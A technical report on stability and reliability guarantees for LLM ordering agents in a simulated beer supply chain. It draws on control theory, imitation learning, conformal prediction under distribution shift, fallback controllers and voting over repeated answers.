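Even after 30,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 1 in 10,000. A firm that needs stronger assurance has to derive some of it from how the system works. Engineers use "stable" for several properties that limit the effect of disturbances, and each rules out a different kind of failure.

### Four meanings of stability

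Let xₜ be the system's deviation from its intended state in week t, such as the number of cases by which a stage's stock position is wrong. Let dₜ be that week's disturbance, such as a mistaken order. A system is input-to-state stable if, for every starting point and every sequence of disturbances,

|xₜ| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(D)

where D is the size of the largest disturbance so far. The function β shrinks to zero over time, so the starting point eventually stops mattering, while γ is zero at D = 0 and grows with D. For example, if a stage corrects half of its deviation each week, its next deviation is ½xₜ + dₜ. With disturbances of at most 4 cases, the limit on its deviation approaches 8.

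This property rules out errors that accumulate without end, as when a stage never corrects anything and drifts one case further off every week. But it does not limit the disturbances themselves, so if an agent can order 4,000 cases by mistake, the guarantee permits a deviation of thousands.

A system is mean-square stable if disturbances with finite variance cannot push the average squared deviation over all possible runs above some fixed limit M:

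E[xₜ²] ≤ M for every week t

That rules out a variance that keeps growing, which can happen when gains are random. It still allows deviations of any size if they are rare enough.

String stability concerns the length of the chain. It requires a constant K, the same for a chain of any length, such that

|deviation at stage k in week t| ≤ K × D for every k and t

when a disturbance of size D enters at one end. This excludes the bullwhip effect. A chain of four order-up-to stages that forecast from incoming orders is input-to-state stable, because each stage multiplies a disturbance by a finite factor. It is not string stable, because those factors multiply together and the product grows with every added stage.

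Long and colleagues also ran their LLM chain with customers who bought exactly 4 cases every week, and the spread of orders between runs still widened upstream and over time. This alone does not prove that the stages amplify disturbances, because each agent adds its own noise. The spread would widen upstream even if every stage passed on incoming orders unchanged.

The property closest to a firm's real concern is a bound on the probability of leaving a safe region S:

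P(the system leaves S at some point before week T) ≤ ε

Such a bound rules out a disaster rate above a stated limit, but only for the stated region, period and starting conditions. The words "at some point" matter because a small weekly risk adds up over a long run.

### Stable averages and unstable variances

When gains are random, as in the earlier example, the variance can grow even while the average deviation shrinks. In an extreme case, an agent either removes a deviation completely or makes it 50% larger each week, with equal probability. The average deviation shrinks by 25% each week, while the average squared deviation grows by 12.5% (0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125). After 20 weeks, the average deviation is 0.3% of its starting value, but the average squared deviation is 10.5 times its starting value. The deviation has vanished in all but about one run in a million, where it is 3,325 times its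 starting size.

This process satisfies a definition of stability that *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes for LLM agents. A run is stable under this definition if its distance V from the states consistent with the agent's goal does not increase in expectation from one step to the next.

The definition gives some protection against disasters. By Ville's inequality, the distance V reaches 100 times its starting value in at most 1% of runs. But the chance of a λ-fold increase may fall as slowly as 1/λ, which is a very heavy tail. The definition is also too strict near the goal. When V is zero, any possible mistake raises the expected distance, so the condition fails.

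A workable version lets the expected distance rise by up to r per step. The probability of reaching a distance of λ within T steps is then at most (V₀ + rT)/λ. If a chain starts at its goal (V₀ = 0), r is 0.1 cases per week and a game lasts 25 weeks, the distance reaches 50 cases in at most 5% of games. To use this bound, an analyst has to verify that the expected rise stays within r in every situation the agent could reach, including those that no test has produced.

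Zhang and colleagues also argue that stability is a property of the harness, the software that chooses what the model sees and handles its outputs, not the model. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another. But they accept that a more capable model can cause fewer problems in the first place, so a guarantee for an agent must specify both the model and its harness.

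### Correcting only part of the gap

The order-up-to theorem sets a lower limit on variance for stages that raise their stock target when orders rise. A stage with a constant target does not meet the theorem's assumptions and can reduce disturbances. The results below follow from the equation for the stock position that Long and colleagues use.

Each week the stage measures the gap g between its target and its stock position and orders a fraction c of it. If its customer then orders u cases,

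next gap = (1 − c) × g + u

With c = 0.5, a surge of 8 cases in a single week raises the stage's orders by 4 cases, then 2, then 1, and so on. The extra orders add up to 8, but the next stage sees a much gentler change. If customer orders vary independently from week to week, the variance of the stage's own orders is that of the incoming orders multiplied by

c² × [1 + (1 − c)² + (1 − c)⁴ + …] = c/(2 − c)

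which is ⅓ for c = 0.5.

Decision noise enters when the agent aims at the wrong target. A shock of e cases to the target changes this week's order by c × e, and later orders gradually undo the change, starting with −c² × e the following week. For independent shocks with variance σ², adding the squares of these effects gives the variance the stage itself contributes, 2c²/(2 − c) × σ². With c = 0.5, this is also ⅓ of σ².

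Each stage's orders are a weighted average of past incoming orders, with positive weights that add up to 1, so noise from one stage can't grow as it moves up the chain. If shocks are also independent between stages, the variance at the fourth stage is at most four times the variance one stage contributes.

| Fraction c corrected each week | Demand variance passed on | Limit on decision variance at the fourth stage | Variance of stock position, relative to demand | Fall in stock position after a lasting rise of 4 cases a week |
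|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 8σ² | 1.00 | 4 cases |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.33σ² | 1.33 | 8 cases |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.18σ² | 2.78 | 20 cases |

For c = 0.5, the exact figure at the fourth stage is 0.44σ², because averaging also smooths out much of the noise. The forecasting chain described earlier, with a = 3 and b = 0.2, reached 64.9σ². If all four agents make the same error in the same week, their contributions no longer partly cancel, and the limit for c = 0.5 rises from 1.33σ² to 5.33σ².

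The last two columns show that with c = 0.5 the stock position varies more and takes longer to recover from a surge. After a lasting rise in demand, it never returns to its old level, because the stage orders 8 cases a week only if the gap stays at 16. In the standard game, each stage's stock would fall by 16 cases instead of 12, so the usual 12 cases would not be enough and every stage would need a higher target.

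A low variance also gives only a weak limit on how often rare failures happen unless we know the shape of the distribution. If σ is one case, the variance of 0.44 alone lets us prove only that the factory's order strays more than 5 cases from its intended value in at most 44% of 25-week games. If the shocks also follow a normal distribution, that share is below one in 100 billion.

LLM agents may be closer to a third example, in which an agent is perfect except that in one decision in 10,000 it sets its target 100 cases too high or too low. Its shocks also have a variance of 1. About 1% of games with 100 decisions contain such a mistake, and a target that is 100 cases too high immediately adds 50 cases to an order. This chain still has rare, expensive failures even though it is input-to-state stable, mean-square stable and string stable.

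### The limits of local information

Most firms would not accept a rule that leaves them with less stock whenever demand rises. Suppose instead that each stage wants to keep the same stock on its shelves, and delivery takes three weeks. When customer demand rises by 4 cases a week, the retailer needs 12 more cases in transit, so it must order a total of 12 cases more than its customers buy.

The wholesaler has to exceed the retailer's orders by another 12 cases, so its orders exceed customer demand by 24. The excess is 36 for the distributor and 48 for the factory. These totals follow from accounting, so they hold whether a formula, a person or an LLM places the orders. A stage can spread the extra orders over more weeks, but its stock will then stay low for longer.

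Control engineers met the same problem in lines of cars. In *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings* (2004), Seiler, Pant and Hedrick studied identical cars with controllers designed to keep a constant distance to the car ahead, using only measurements of that distance. If the leader speeds up, the second car falls behind and has to drive faster than the leader for a while to restore the distance. The third car then has to drive faster than the second for a while, and so on down the line.

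They proved that no linear controller of this kind can prevent some fluctuations from growing at every car. Let T(ω) be the factor by which a car enlarges or shrinks a fluctuation of frequency ω in the position of the car ahead. If the controller leaves no lasting error in the distance at constant speed, then

∫ ln|T(ω)| / ω² dω ≥ 0

over all positive frequencies. A car cannot follow very rapid movements, so |T| is below 1 and its logarithm is negative at high frequencies. To compensate, |T| must exceed 1 at some lower frequency. Better tuning can only change which fluctuations grow and how fast. The same is true of identical linear ordering rules that respond only to incoming orders and keep shelf stock constant.

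The result may not hold if its assumptions are relaxed. For example, if drivers leave a larger distance at higher speeds, a suitable controller can stop the growth with only local information. The partial-correction rule similarly lets the gap between target and stock position widen when demand rises. Although a wider gap makes a motorway safer, it leaves a retailer with less beer when customers want more.

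Another option is to share information. If every car also knows what the leader is doing, it doesn't have to infer this from the distorted movements of the car in front. In a supply chain, each stage could replace what its own customer ordered but base its forecasts on the retailer's sales. For a = 3 and b = 0.2, the variance of the factory's orders would then be 12.2 times that of customer demand, compared with at least 45.7 times if each stage forecasts from the orders it receives. Decision noise at the factory would fall from 64.9σ² to 8σ², because no stage would mistake another's error for a change in demand.

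Sharing information does not remove the 48 extra cases, and the agents have to use it sensibly. In Long and colleagues' 20-week games, showing all agents the current customer demand lowered the average cost by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. These are changes in the mean, so they do not show whether the chain became string stable.

### Model errors as bounded disturbances

The rules above are short formulas, while an LLM has billions of parameters. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of LLMs in control systems, suggests keeping the LLM out of the fast decisions. A conventional controller with proven stability would act on the system, and the LLM would only adjust the controller's settings from time to time. In a supply chain, for example, the LLM could choose the stock target and leave the weekly orders to the partial-correction rule.

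They write the LLM's setting as the ideal one plus an error δ, and assume that large errors are rare:

P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε)

Here β(ε) bounds how often the error exceeds ε. If the controller's action changes by at most L for each unit of change in its settings, an error of δ changes the action by at most L × |δ|. For the partial-correction rule, L is c. When the controller is input-to-state stable, the analyst can treat the LLM's mistakes like any other disturbance and bound their effect.

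Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem" and acknowledge that nobody can yet supply the required bound on the error. An LLM can be confident when it is wrong, so its stated confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether it is right. They find almost no formal stability analyses of systems with an LLM in the loop.

Input-to-state stability depends on the largest disturbance in the whole run, whereas the formula above limits each error separately. An error that is rare per decision can still occur in most runs of 100 independent decisions. To keep 99.9% of such runs within the limit, the error must exceed ε in at most one decision in 100,000. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent test decisions with no error above ε, so applying the stability proof still requires measuring rare failures.

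The approach still has practical value, because it shows how the choice of role affects what a firm can prove. Du and Chan sort existing systems into three groups:

- The LLM writes a controller in advance, and engineers verify it before use.
- The LLM adjusts a verified controller during operation.
- The LLM chooses the actions itself.

The available guarantees weaken from the top of the list to the bottom, where Long and colleagues' ordering agents belong.

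### Agents that change their own rules

An agent may also switch strategies, adapt its settings, call other programs or revise its goals while the system is running. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) gives conditions under which a system remains stable despite such changes. It starts from the rate at which deviations shrink when nothing else changes. Adaptation, goal revision, delay, switching between strategies and reorganisation of the agent's workflow each subtract from that rate, and the system is stable if the remainder is positive. Eslami and Yu call this a "stability budget".

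Switching can be dangerous even between strategies that are stable on their own. Each switch may multiply the measure of deviation by up to a factor ν, so the system needs time to recover before the next one. If r is the rate of recovery and adaptation uses up an amount s of it, the condition is

average time between switches > ln ν / (r − s)

Suppose ν is 2 and r is 0.5 per week. Without adaptation, the agent must wait an average of at least 1.4 weeks between switches. If adaptation reduces r by 0.3 per week, the minimum rises to 3.5 weeks. An ordering agent that changed its whole strategy every Monday would not meet either minimum, even if each choice looked sensible by itself.

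A firm could enforce the waiting time with hysteresis, the principle that stops a thermostat from turning the heating on and off every few seconds. The agent switches strategy when a score rises above h and switches back only when the score falls below −h. If the score moves by at most M per week, at least 2h/M weeks pass between switches. But a small change in wording may reverse an LLM's preference, and then no useful M exists unless a separate program calculates the score.

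In a simulated system with two variables, the formula predicted a minimum of 1.30 seconds between switches, and the actual limit was about 1.2 seconds. This is encouraging for the theory, but the simulation contained no LLM. Eslami and Yu add several caveats:

- The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates them may still be stable.
- The constants may be hard to verify for an LLM.
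- The model leaves out misunderstandings of language.
- The analysis covers a single agent.

With several agents, one may control the rate of adaptation and another the switching, so no single agent could check the whole budget. The theorems also have a more basic gap for this report. They conclude that all deviations die away, but they don't include random decision errors that keep occurring, which are the main source of variation in Long and colleagues' chain.

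### Whether a language model has usable bounds

Many stability proofs rely on a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much an output can change for a given change in the input. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), by Tacheny, argues that nobody can verify such bounds for an LLM that transforms text according to a prompt. The paper therefore measures what happens when an LLM repeatedly processes its own output.

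The experiment ran two loops for 50 rounds each, using an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and a single starting sentence about music. When the prompt asked the model to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning, the text settled. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, each version scored 0.82 to 0.95 for similarity to the one before, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. When the prompt asked for a summary followed by a negation of its main idea, similarity between successive versions varied between about 0.2 and 0.6, and the text never settled.

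The comparison suggests that whether a loop converges depends on the task as well as the model. It covers only one model, one sentence and 50 rounds, so it can't establish much more, and Tacheny claims no formal guarantee. The method for finding stable regions also requires neighbouring versions to be similar, so it couldn't distinguish a loop that alternated perfectly between a statement and its opposite from one that wandered.

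The measured deviations also do not translate directly into losses. The method represents every text as a point on a sphere, where the distance between points is limited, so the deviation is bounded even if the text is absurd. In a supply chain, "order 8 cases" and "order 800 cases" are almost identical sentences with very different consequences. A useful bound has to limit the order size, which a program outside the model can enforce directly.

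Suppose the partial-correction rule proposes an order and the LLM may change it by at most k cases. Each change can disturb that stage's orders by up to 2k cases in total, with up to k when the LLM makes the change and up to k later as the rule undoes it. Since disturbances do not grow between stages, the factory's orders stay within 8k cases (16 if k = 2) of what they would have been without the LLMs' changes.

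This limit holds even if all four LLMs make the worst possible choices every week, so it needs no assumption about how often they err or whether they err together. But it also leaves the agents little room to improve on the rule. An agent that correctly foresees that demand will triple can order only 2 cases more than the rule proposes. Long and colleagues tested a looser limit, on each agent's total spending.

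### A simple controller as a fallback

A firm can give the LLM more freedom if a verified controller can take over in time. Lui Sha described this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex, higher-performing controller runs the system while the system's state stays in a region from which a simple, proven controller can recover. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the state leaves that region. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

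The proof then has to cover the simple controller, the monitor and the boundary of the region, but not the complex controller.

Control barrier functions provide a way to enforce such a boundary. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and allows only actions that satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

where α lies between 0 and 1. The system may then approach the edge but never cross it. Suppose a stage's stock position must not exceed 100 cases, so h is 100 minus the position, and α is 0.5. At a position of 60, h is 40 and must stay at 20 or more, so the stage may order up to 20 cases. If the agent asks for 12, the filter lets the order through, and if it asks for 40, the filter cuts it to 20.

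Excess stock is easy to prevent in this way, because a stage can always order nothing. Shortages are harder to prevent, because new beer takes three weeks to arrive. If customers never order more than 12 cases a week, the stage must keep at least 36 cases in stock and on order, net of backlog, after each order. The monitor has to step in when this total would fall below 36, even if the shelves are still full. If it waited until they were empty, no controller could prevent the shortage.

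The 36 cases protect the stage only if the assumptions hold. If customers order 16 cases a week, or if the supplier runs out, the stage can run short even if the monitor and fallback work as designed. The proof for the retailer therefore depends on a guarantee about the wholesaler's deliveries, which in turn depends on the distributor. A false stock record can also make the monitor fail.

Du and Chan report that proven filters already exist for some groups of machines. In SwarmGPT, for instance, an LLM proposes the movements of a group of drones, and an optimisation program corrects them. Of the methods they survey for coordinating several agents, they consider a certified filter around the LLM the only one with a real safety guarantee today. But preventing a collision is simpler than protecting a supply chain, because each drone can respond immediately and the program has every drone's position.

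Even with a valid fallback, the cost of ordinary operation has no proven bound. An LLM could keep a stage within its limits and still lose money every week, or hit the limits so often that the simple controller makes most of the decisions. Frequent switching can itself destabilise the chain, so the monitor also needs a waiting time or hysteresis. A proof that one stage can recover while the others behave normally does not cover a surge in demand that makes all four stages switch to their fallbacks together.

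## Guarantees when operating conditions change

A stock of 36 cases protects a stage only if customers never order more than 12 cases a week and the supplier delivers on time. Test results also depend on conditions. Statisticians call a difference between test conditions and operating conditions a distribution shift.

### What can change

The outside world can change when customers buy more, a supplier closes, or users phrase their requests carelessly. Careless phrasing lowered success rates in Princeton's paraphrase tests. Long and colleagues also tested this kind of change by running trained agents on new demand.

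The system can change while the world stays the same. If a warehouse program starts to report pallets instead of cases, an agent that reads "3" as three cases may order far too much. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. Its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed. A firm can delay changes to its system by keeping an old model or tool until it has tested the new one, but it has no such control over changes in its customers.

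An agent's own actions can also take it into untested situations, even if neither the world nor the model changes. Tests of single decisions that each start from normal conditions miss these situations, but tests of complete runs include them because the agent creates them during the test.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Suppose a firm trains an agent to copy an expert planner, using records in which stock is always close to 12 cases. At those stock levels, the agent departs from the expert's choice in 1% of weeks. One such mistake, an order that is far too large, leaves it with 60 cases, a level that never appears in the records. In the worst case, it then gets every later week wrong too. In that worst case, the agent gets an average of 3.0 weeks wrong in a 25-week game, compared with 0.25 if each mistake affected only its own week. In a 50-week game it gets 10.9 weeks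 wrong on average, 3.6 times as many for twice the length.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the general bound. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert creates, and each of T steps costs between 0 and 1, then

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

The square appears because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some tasks do show this quadratic growth.

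Their remedy, DAgger, trains the learner on situations it has created itself. In each round, the learner acts, the expert states what he would have done in each situation, and the learner trains on all the answers collected so far. If the learner's error rate in its own situations is ε, its extra loss over T steps is at most u × T × ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 3 and ε = 1%, a 25-week game has at most 0.75 extra wrong weeks. But if one order can bankrupt the firm, u may be as large as the rest of the run, and the extra loss can again grow quadratically with the length of the run. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even if it can question the expert.

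A learner trained only on records of an expert's decisions can sometimes avoid quadratic growth in its extra loss as runs get longer. By analysing whole runs instead of single decisions, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this loss need only grow linearly if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the learner can represent the expert's rule exactly. If the expert chooses at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. Both conditions are doubtful for LLM agents, since a teacher LLM usually samples its answers and a small model may be unable to copy a large one exactly.

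Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured the drift in coding agents. They compared the histories of student models trained to copy Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the teacher's own histories, over 50 runs on each of ten programming problems. The distance between them dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing.

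They then let the student start each task, had the teacher take over at a random turn, and trained the student on the teacher's part of the successful runs. With about 2,000 training runs, replacing half of the teacher's runs with these mixed runs raised the larger student's success rate from 34.4% to 39.0%. They note that DAgger's guarantee is not known to apply to this method.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original DAgger method. Student and teacher took turns at random, and the teacher gave its own answer at every turn. Two small students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of tasks, compared with 23.4% and 26.2% for the best alternative training method. These are gains in average success, so they do not show whether the most damaging runs became rarer.

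### How far a rare failure rate can move

Suppose a system has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 under test conditions. If operating conditions make no outcome more than 50 times as likely as it was in testing, the failure rate can rise to at most 1 in 200.

Another way to limit a shift is by total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If this distance is at most 1%, a tested failure rate of 0.01% can rise to as much as 1.01%, about 100 times as high. The rate nearly reaches that limit if 99% of runs proceed as before and the other 1% meet a condition in which the system always fails.

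| Limit on the shift | Highest failure rate if the tested rate was 10% | Highest failure rate if the tested rate was 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome more than 1.1 times as likely | 11% | 0.011% |
| Total-variation distance of at most 1% | 11% | 1.01% |
| No outcome more than 50 times as likely | 100% | 0.5% |

A distance of 1% hardly affects an estimate of the average success rate, but it is much larger than the rate of a rare failure. It is also hard to rule out. If a new condition affects 1% of runs, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 30 runs will not include it. To rule out conditions that affect more than 1 run in 10,000, a firm would have to observe about 30,000 runs in operation, which is as many as it would need to measure the failure rate there directly.

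Small changes to each decision also add up over a run. Suppose a model update moves at most 0.1% of the probability from some actions to others in any situation. Over 100 decisions, up to 9.5% of runs may differ from what the old version would have done, so the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.01% to about 9.5%. Limits based on the ratio of new to old probabilities weaken even faster. If the update makes no action more than 10% likelier in any situation, a particular run of 100 actions may still become 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely. Multiplying the old 0.01% limit by 13,800 gives more than 100%, so the old test no longer limits the failure rate.

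### Guarantees over a stated set of conditions

Distributionally robust optimisation starts from a set U of probability distributions that might describe the operating conditions. It chooses the decision x whose mean loss is lowest in the worst case:

min over x of max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(x)]

Suppose a retailer has to decide how many cases to stock for a week in which customers will want either 8 or 16. Each leftover case costs 0.50 and each missing case costs 1.00. If the chance that customers want 16 is 10%, stocking 8 is best, with a mean cost of 0.80. But if the retailer knows only that this chance is between 5% and 40%, stocking 8 could cost as much as 3.20 on average. Stocking 13 costs at most 2.70 on average anywhere in that range, and no other whole number of cases has a lower maximum.

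If the chance really is 10%, the guarantee raises the retailer's average cost from 0.80 to 2.55. It also doesn't cover a demand for 24 cases, which would cost the retailer 11.

Tunctürk and colleagues calculated a guarantee of this kind for a team of three LLMs that read chemical hazard pages and vote. The team is more likely to fail on substances with several hazard statements. Assuming these make up 80% of its work, the estimated failure rate is between 3.6% and 6.2%. When the researchers let that share vary from 65% to 95%, the range widened to 2.9% to 6.7%. The wider range allows for a different mix of familiar cases, but not for a new page layout that makes every case harder.

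A robust Markov decision process extends the approach to linked decisions. The planner lists the possible situations and actions, and for each situation s and action a specifies a set P(s, a) of possible probabilities for what happens next. Working backwards from the end of the run, the planner calculates

V(s) = min over a of max over p in P(s, a) of { cost(s, a) + Σ p(s′) × V(s′) }

where V(s) is the lowest worst-case cost still to come and the sum covers all possible next situations s′.

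The calculation is manageable because it picks the worst probabilities separately for each situation. The retailer would therefore have to plan as if a surge were likely whenever stock is low and unlikely whenever stock is high, even if the true chance is the same every week. This policy is often too cautious, but linking the probabilities across situations generally makes the problem much harder. LLM agents are also difficult to handle because their situation includes all the text they have read. A planner could instead track only stock, backlog and deliveries, and assume that the LLM may place any order up to a fixed limit.

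### CVaR as a worst-case mean

CVaR (the average loss in the worst given fraction of runs) is itself a guarantee over a set of conditions. If P is the tested distribution, then

CVaR_α = the highest mean loss under any Q that makes no outcome more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely as P does

The ten losses from the start of this report (8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 60) illustrate why. Each has a probability of 10%. If any of them may become up to five times as likely, the mean is highest when the losses of 60 and 12 each have a probability of 50% and the others have zero. The mean is then 36, the same as the average of the worst 20% of the original runs. For any other distribution, the worst reweighting likewise raises the probabilities of the largest losses as far as allowed, starting with the largest, until they total 100%.

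A firm that limits its CVaR therefore also limits its mean loss under any such shift, but the CVaR can still rise. If outcomes may become 50 times as likely, the worst 1% of runs in operation can be as bad as the worst 0.02% in the test. For System B, which loses 10,090 in one run in 1,000 and 90 in the others, the 99% CVaR could rise from 1,090 to 10,090. A tester would need 50 times as many runs in total to see as many from the worst 0.02% as from the worst 1%.

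### Who chooses the set

Test data cannot determine how large the set should be, because the set has to include conditions that have not occurred yet. The people who choose the set may also have different interests. A vendor that has to honour a guarantee will prefer a small set, while its customer will want a larger one, at least until the extra stock costs more than the protection is worth.

A limit such as "no outcome becomes more than 50 times as likely" is convenient for proofs, but nobody can directly observe whether it holds. A contract would be more useful if it named conditions that the firm can monitor, such as demand of at most 16 cases a week, delivery within four weeks and a list of approved model versions. When one of these conditions fails, the firm knows the guarantee has lapsed and can switch to a fallback.

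### Conformal prediction and changing inputs

Conformal prediction turns any forecast into a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Suppose a program has forecast demand for 99 past weeks. To get a 90% range for the next week, it takes the 90th smallest of its 99 errors and extends the range by that amount on either side of the new forecast. If the 99 past weeks and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls within the range 90% of the time.

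This works for any forecasting method, including an LLM. But a range that fails only once in 10,000 weeks needs at least 9,999 past weeks, and a shift breaks the assumption that the weeks are exchangeable. Tibshirani and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), repair the method for cases where only the inputs change. They weight each past error by

w(x) = probability of input x in operation / probability of x in the past data

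This works only if the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same and the analyst knows the weights or estimates them very accurately. *JAWS* (2022) states that every input that occurs in operation must also have been possible in the past data.

Weighting also makes the data less informative, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) discusses. If 100 of 10,000 past cases occurred during a sales promotion, but half of future cases will, each promotion case has a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 10,000 cases are equivalent to only about 396 equally weighted ones.

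### Long-run coverage and clusters of failures

A program can also adjust its range without knowing how conditions are changing. In the method of Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the program aims for a miss rate of αₜ in week t and then updates it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ)

Here α is the desired long-run miss rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and missₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. A miss widens the next range and a hit narrows it slightly. If αₜ falls below zero, the range becomes infinite and cannot miss. After T weeks, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

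(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

whatever happens in the world. With α and α₁ at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the value in their experiments, the limit is 181/T. It takes 18,100 weeks to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target.

Long-run coverage is an average, so it permits clusters of failures. With the same settings, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, and αₜ falls below zero only after 23 misses in a row. The program could therefore miss demand in each of the first 23 weeks of a 25-week game without violating the guarantee. After a long calm period in which repeated hits have narrowed the range, more than 220 misses in a row are possible. Raising γ to 0.05 would cut the first cluster to three misses, but the range would then be infinite, and so useless for placing orders, for the next seven weeks.

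The guarantee also counts every miss equally, even though a program could be right in the nine weeks out of ten that are quiet and wrong in every surge, when mistakes are more serious.

In Gibbs and Candès's test on stock-market volatility, the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to its 90% target even for Fannie Mae, whose volatility the fixed method failed to cover during the 2008 crisis. However, they measured coverage over moving periods of 500 trading days, so a bad week could easily go unnoticed. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods. It acknowledges that the first paper's short-term result relies on assumptions, such as knowing the size of the shift, that cannot reasonably be expected to hold in practice.

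Forcing the long-run average to be very exact also makes individual ranges less accurate. If each of 10,000 ranges independently has a 10% chance of missing, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 30. A program that must always stay within 5 of the expected number has to offset ordinary luck by making some ranges too wide and others too narrow. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that, in stable conditions, a suitable program can be about as accurate from step to step as ordinary conformal prediction if the permitted deviation of the average shrinks no faster than 1/√T, and that a stricter limit makes it less accurate.

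### Guarantees for LLMs under shift

Most recent work on LLMs applies these methods to single answers. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the weights from embeddings, numerical representations of the prompts' meaning. Its method achieves better coverage than the standard one on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) includes tests of GPT-5.4 on 30,000 questions whose source switches between two collections. The target level in these tests is 10%, a thousand times higher than a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

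*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examines guarantees that an LLM's statements are factual. When Llama-3.2-3B scored the statements and the calibration data came from a different distribution than the test data, the guarantee often failed on all three datasets. Some scoring methods that had seemed robust with Qwen3-4B did worse with Llama, so robustness with one model is weak evidence of robustness with another.

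Other agents can also invalidate a guarantee. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated models that answered alone and then showed them other agents' answers. When those agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. Weighting the inputs cannot restore the coverage, because the question is the same and only the model's response has changed. Even if we count the other agents' answers as part of the input, the calibration data contain no comparable cases to weight.

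The same paper tested a safeguard that uses conformal prediction to decide whether a team of agents should act or ask a person. When the false consensus flipped the answer, the safeguard accepted the wrong answer 12% of the time with the pooled models and 71% with Qwen2.5-32B alone.

*Green SARC* (2026) comes closer to controlling an agent's losses, because it predicts upper limits on what agents will spend. A fixed limit calibrated on short conversations covered 98.8% of cases in long ones, above the 90% target. Adaptive conformal inference brought coverage down to 90.0%. The paper counts this as an improvement because the fixed limit had rejected work needlessly. But the share of cases above the limit rose from 1.2% to 10%, so a firm worried about rare overspending might reasonably prefer the fixed limit.

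A system can also refuse to decide when it cannot support its guarantee. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) studies this option for changes in inputs, and *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) studies it for decision models based on LLMs. Suppose a wholesaler's ordering agent keeps its error rate below 1% by abstaining in 40% of weeks. Those weeks will probably include most of the surges, and the wholesaler needs another safe way to order during those weeks. Without one, abstaining is itself a risk, because the wholesaler will soon run out of stock.

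## What voting, training and limits on actions achieve

Long and colleagues used the Beer Game to test four ways a firm can try to make its agents more reliable: taking a vote among repeated answers, training the model, limiting its actions and giving it better information. Training and spending limits narrowed the range of costs considerably, but voting did not.

### Voting over repeated answers

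If an agent's orders vary only because of random sampling, asking it the same question many times and taking the most common answer should make them more consistent. Long and colleagues asked for 10 answers to each weekly prompt, or 100 in another test, and placed the most common order. Orders still varied widely between runs, and extreme orders still occurred. Using the median answer gave similar results.

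They conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering policy. It overreacts to backlogs and neglects beer in transit, so taking more samples only repeats the same faulty reasoning. This explains why the orders stay bad but not why they still differ between runs. If the model made the same mistake nearly every time, the vote would produce the same wrong order in every run, and because all the games start in the same situation and have the same demand, they would stay identical to the end.

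If two orders were almost equally popular, the result of a vote would stay uncertain. The table shows how often the less popular order wins if a coin toss settles ties.

| Support for the more popular order | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 10% | 0.002% |
| 60% | 40% | 27% | 2% |
| 55% | 45% | 38% | 16% |
| 51% | 49% | 48% | 42% |

Even a 2% chance per decision adds up over a game. If all 100 decisions were that close, nearly nine in ten runs would contain at least one order that most answers did not support.

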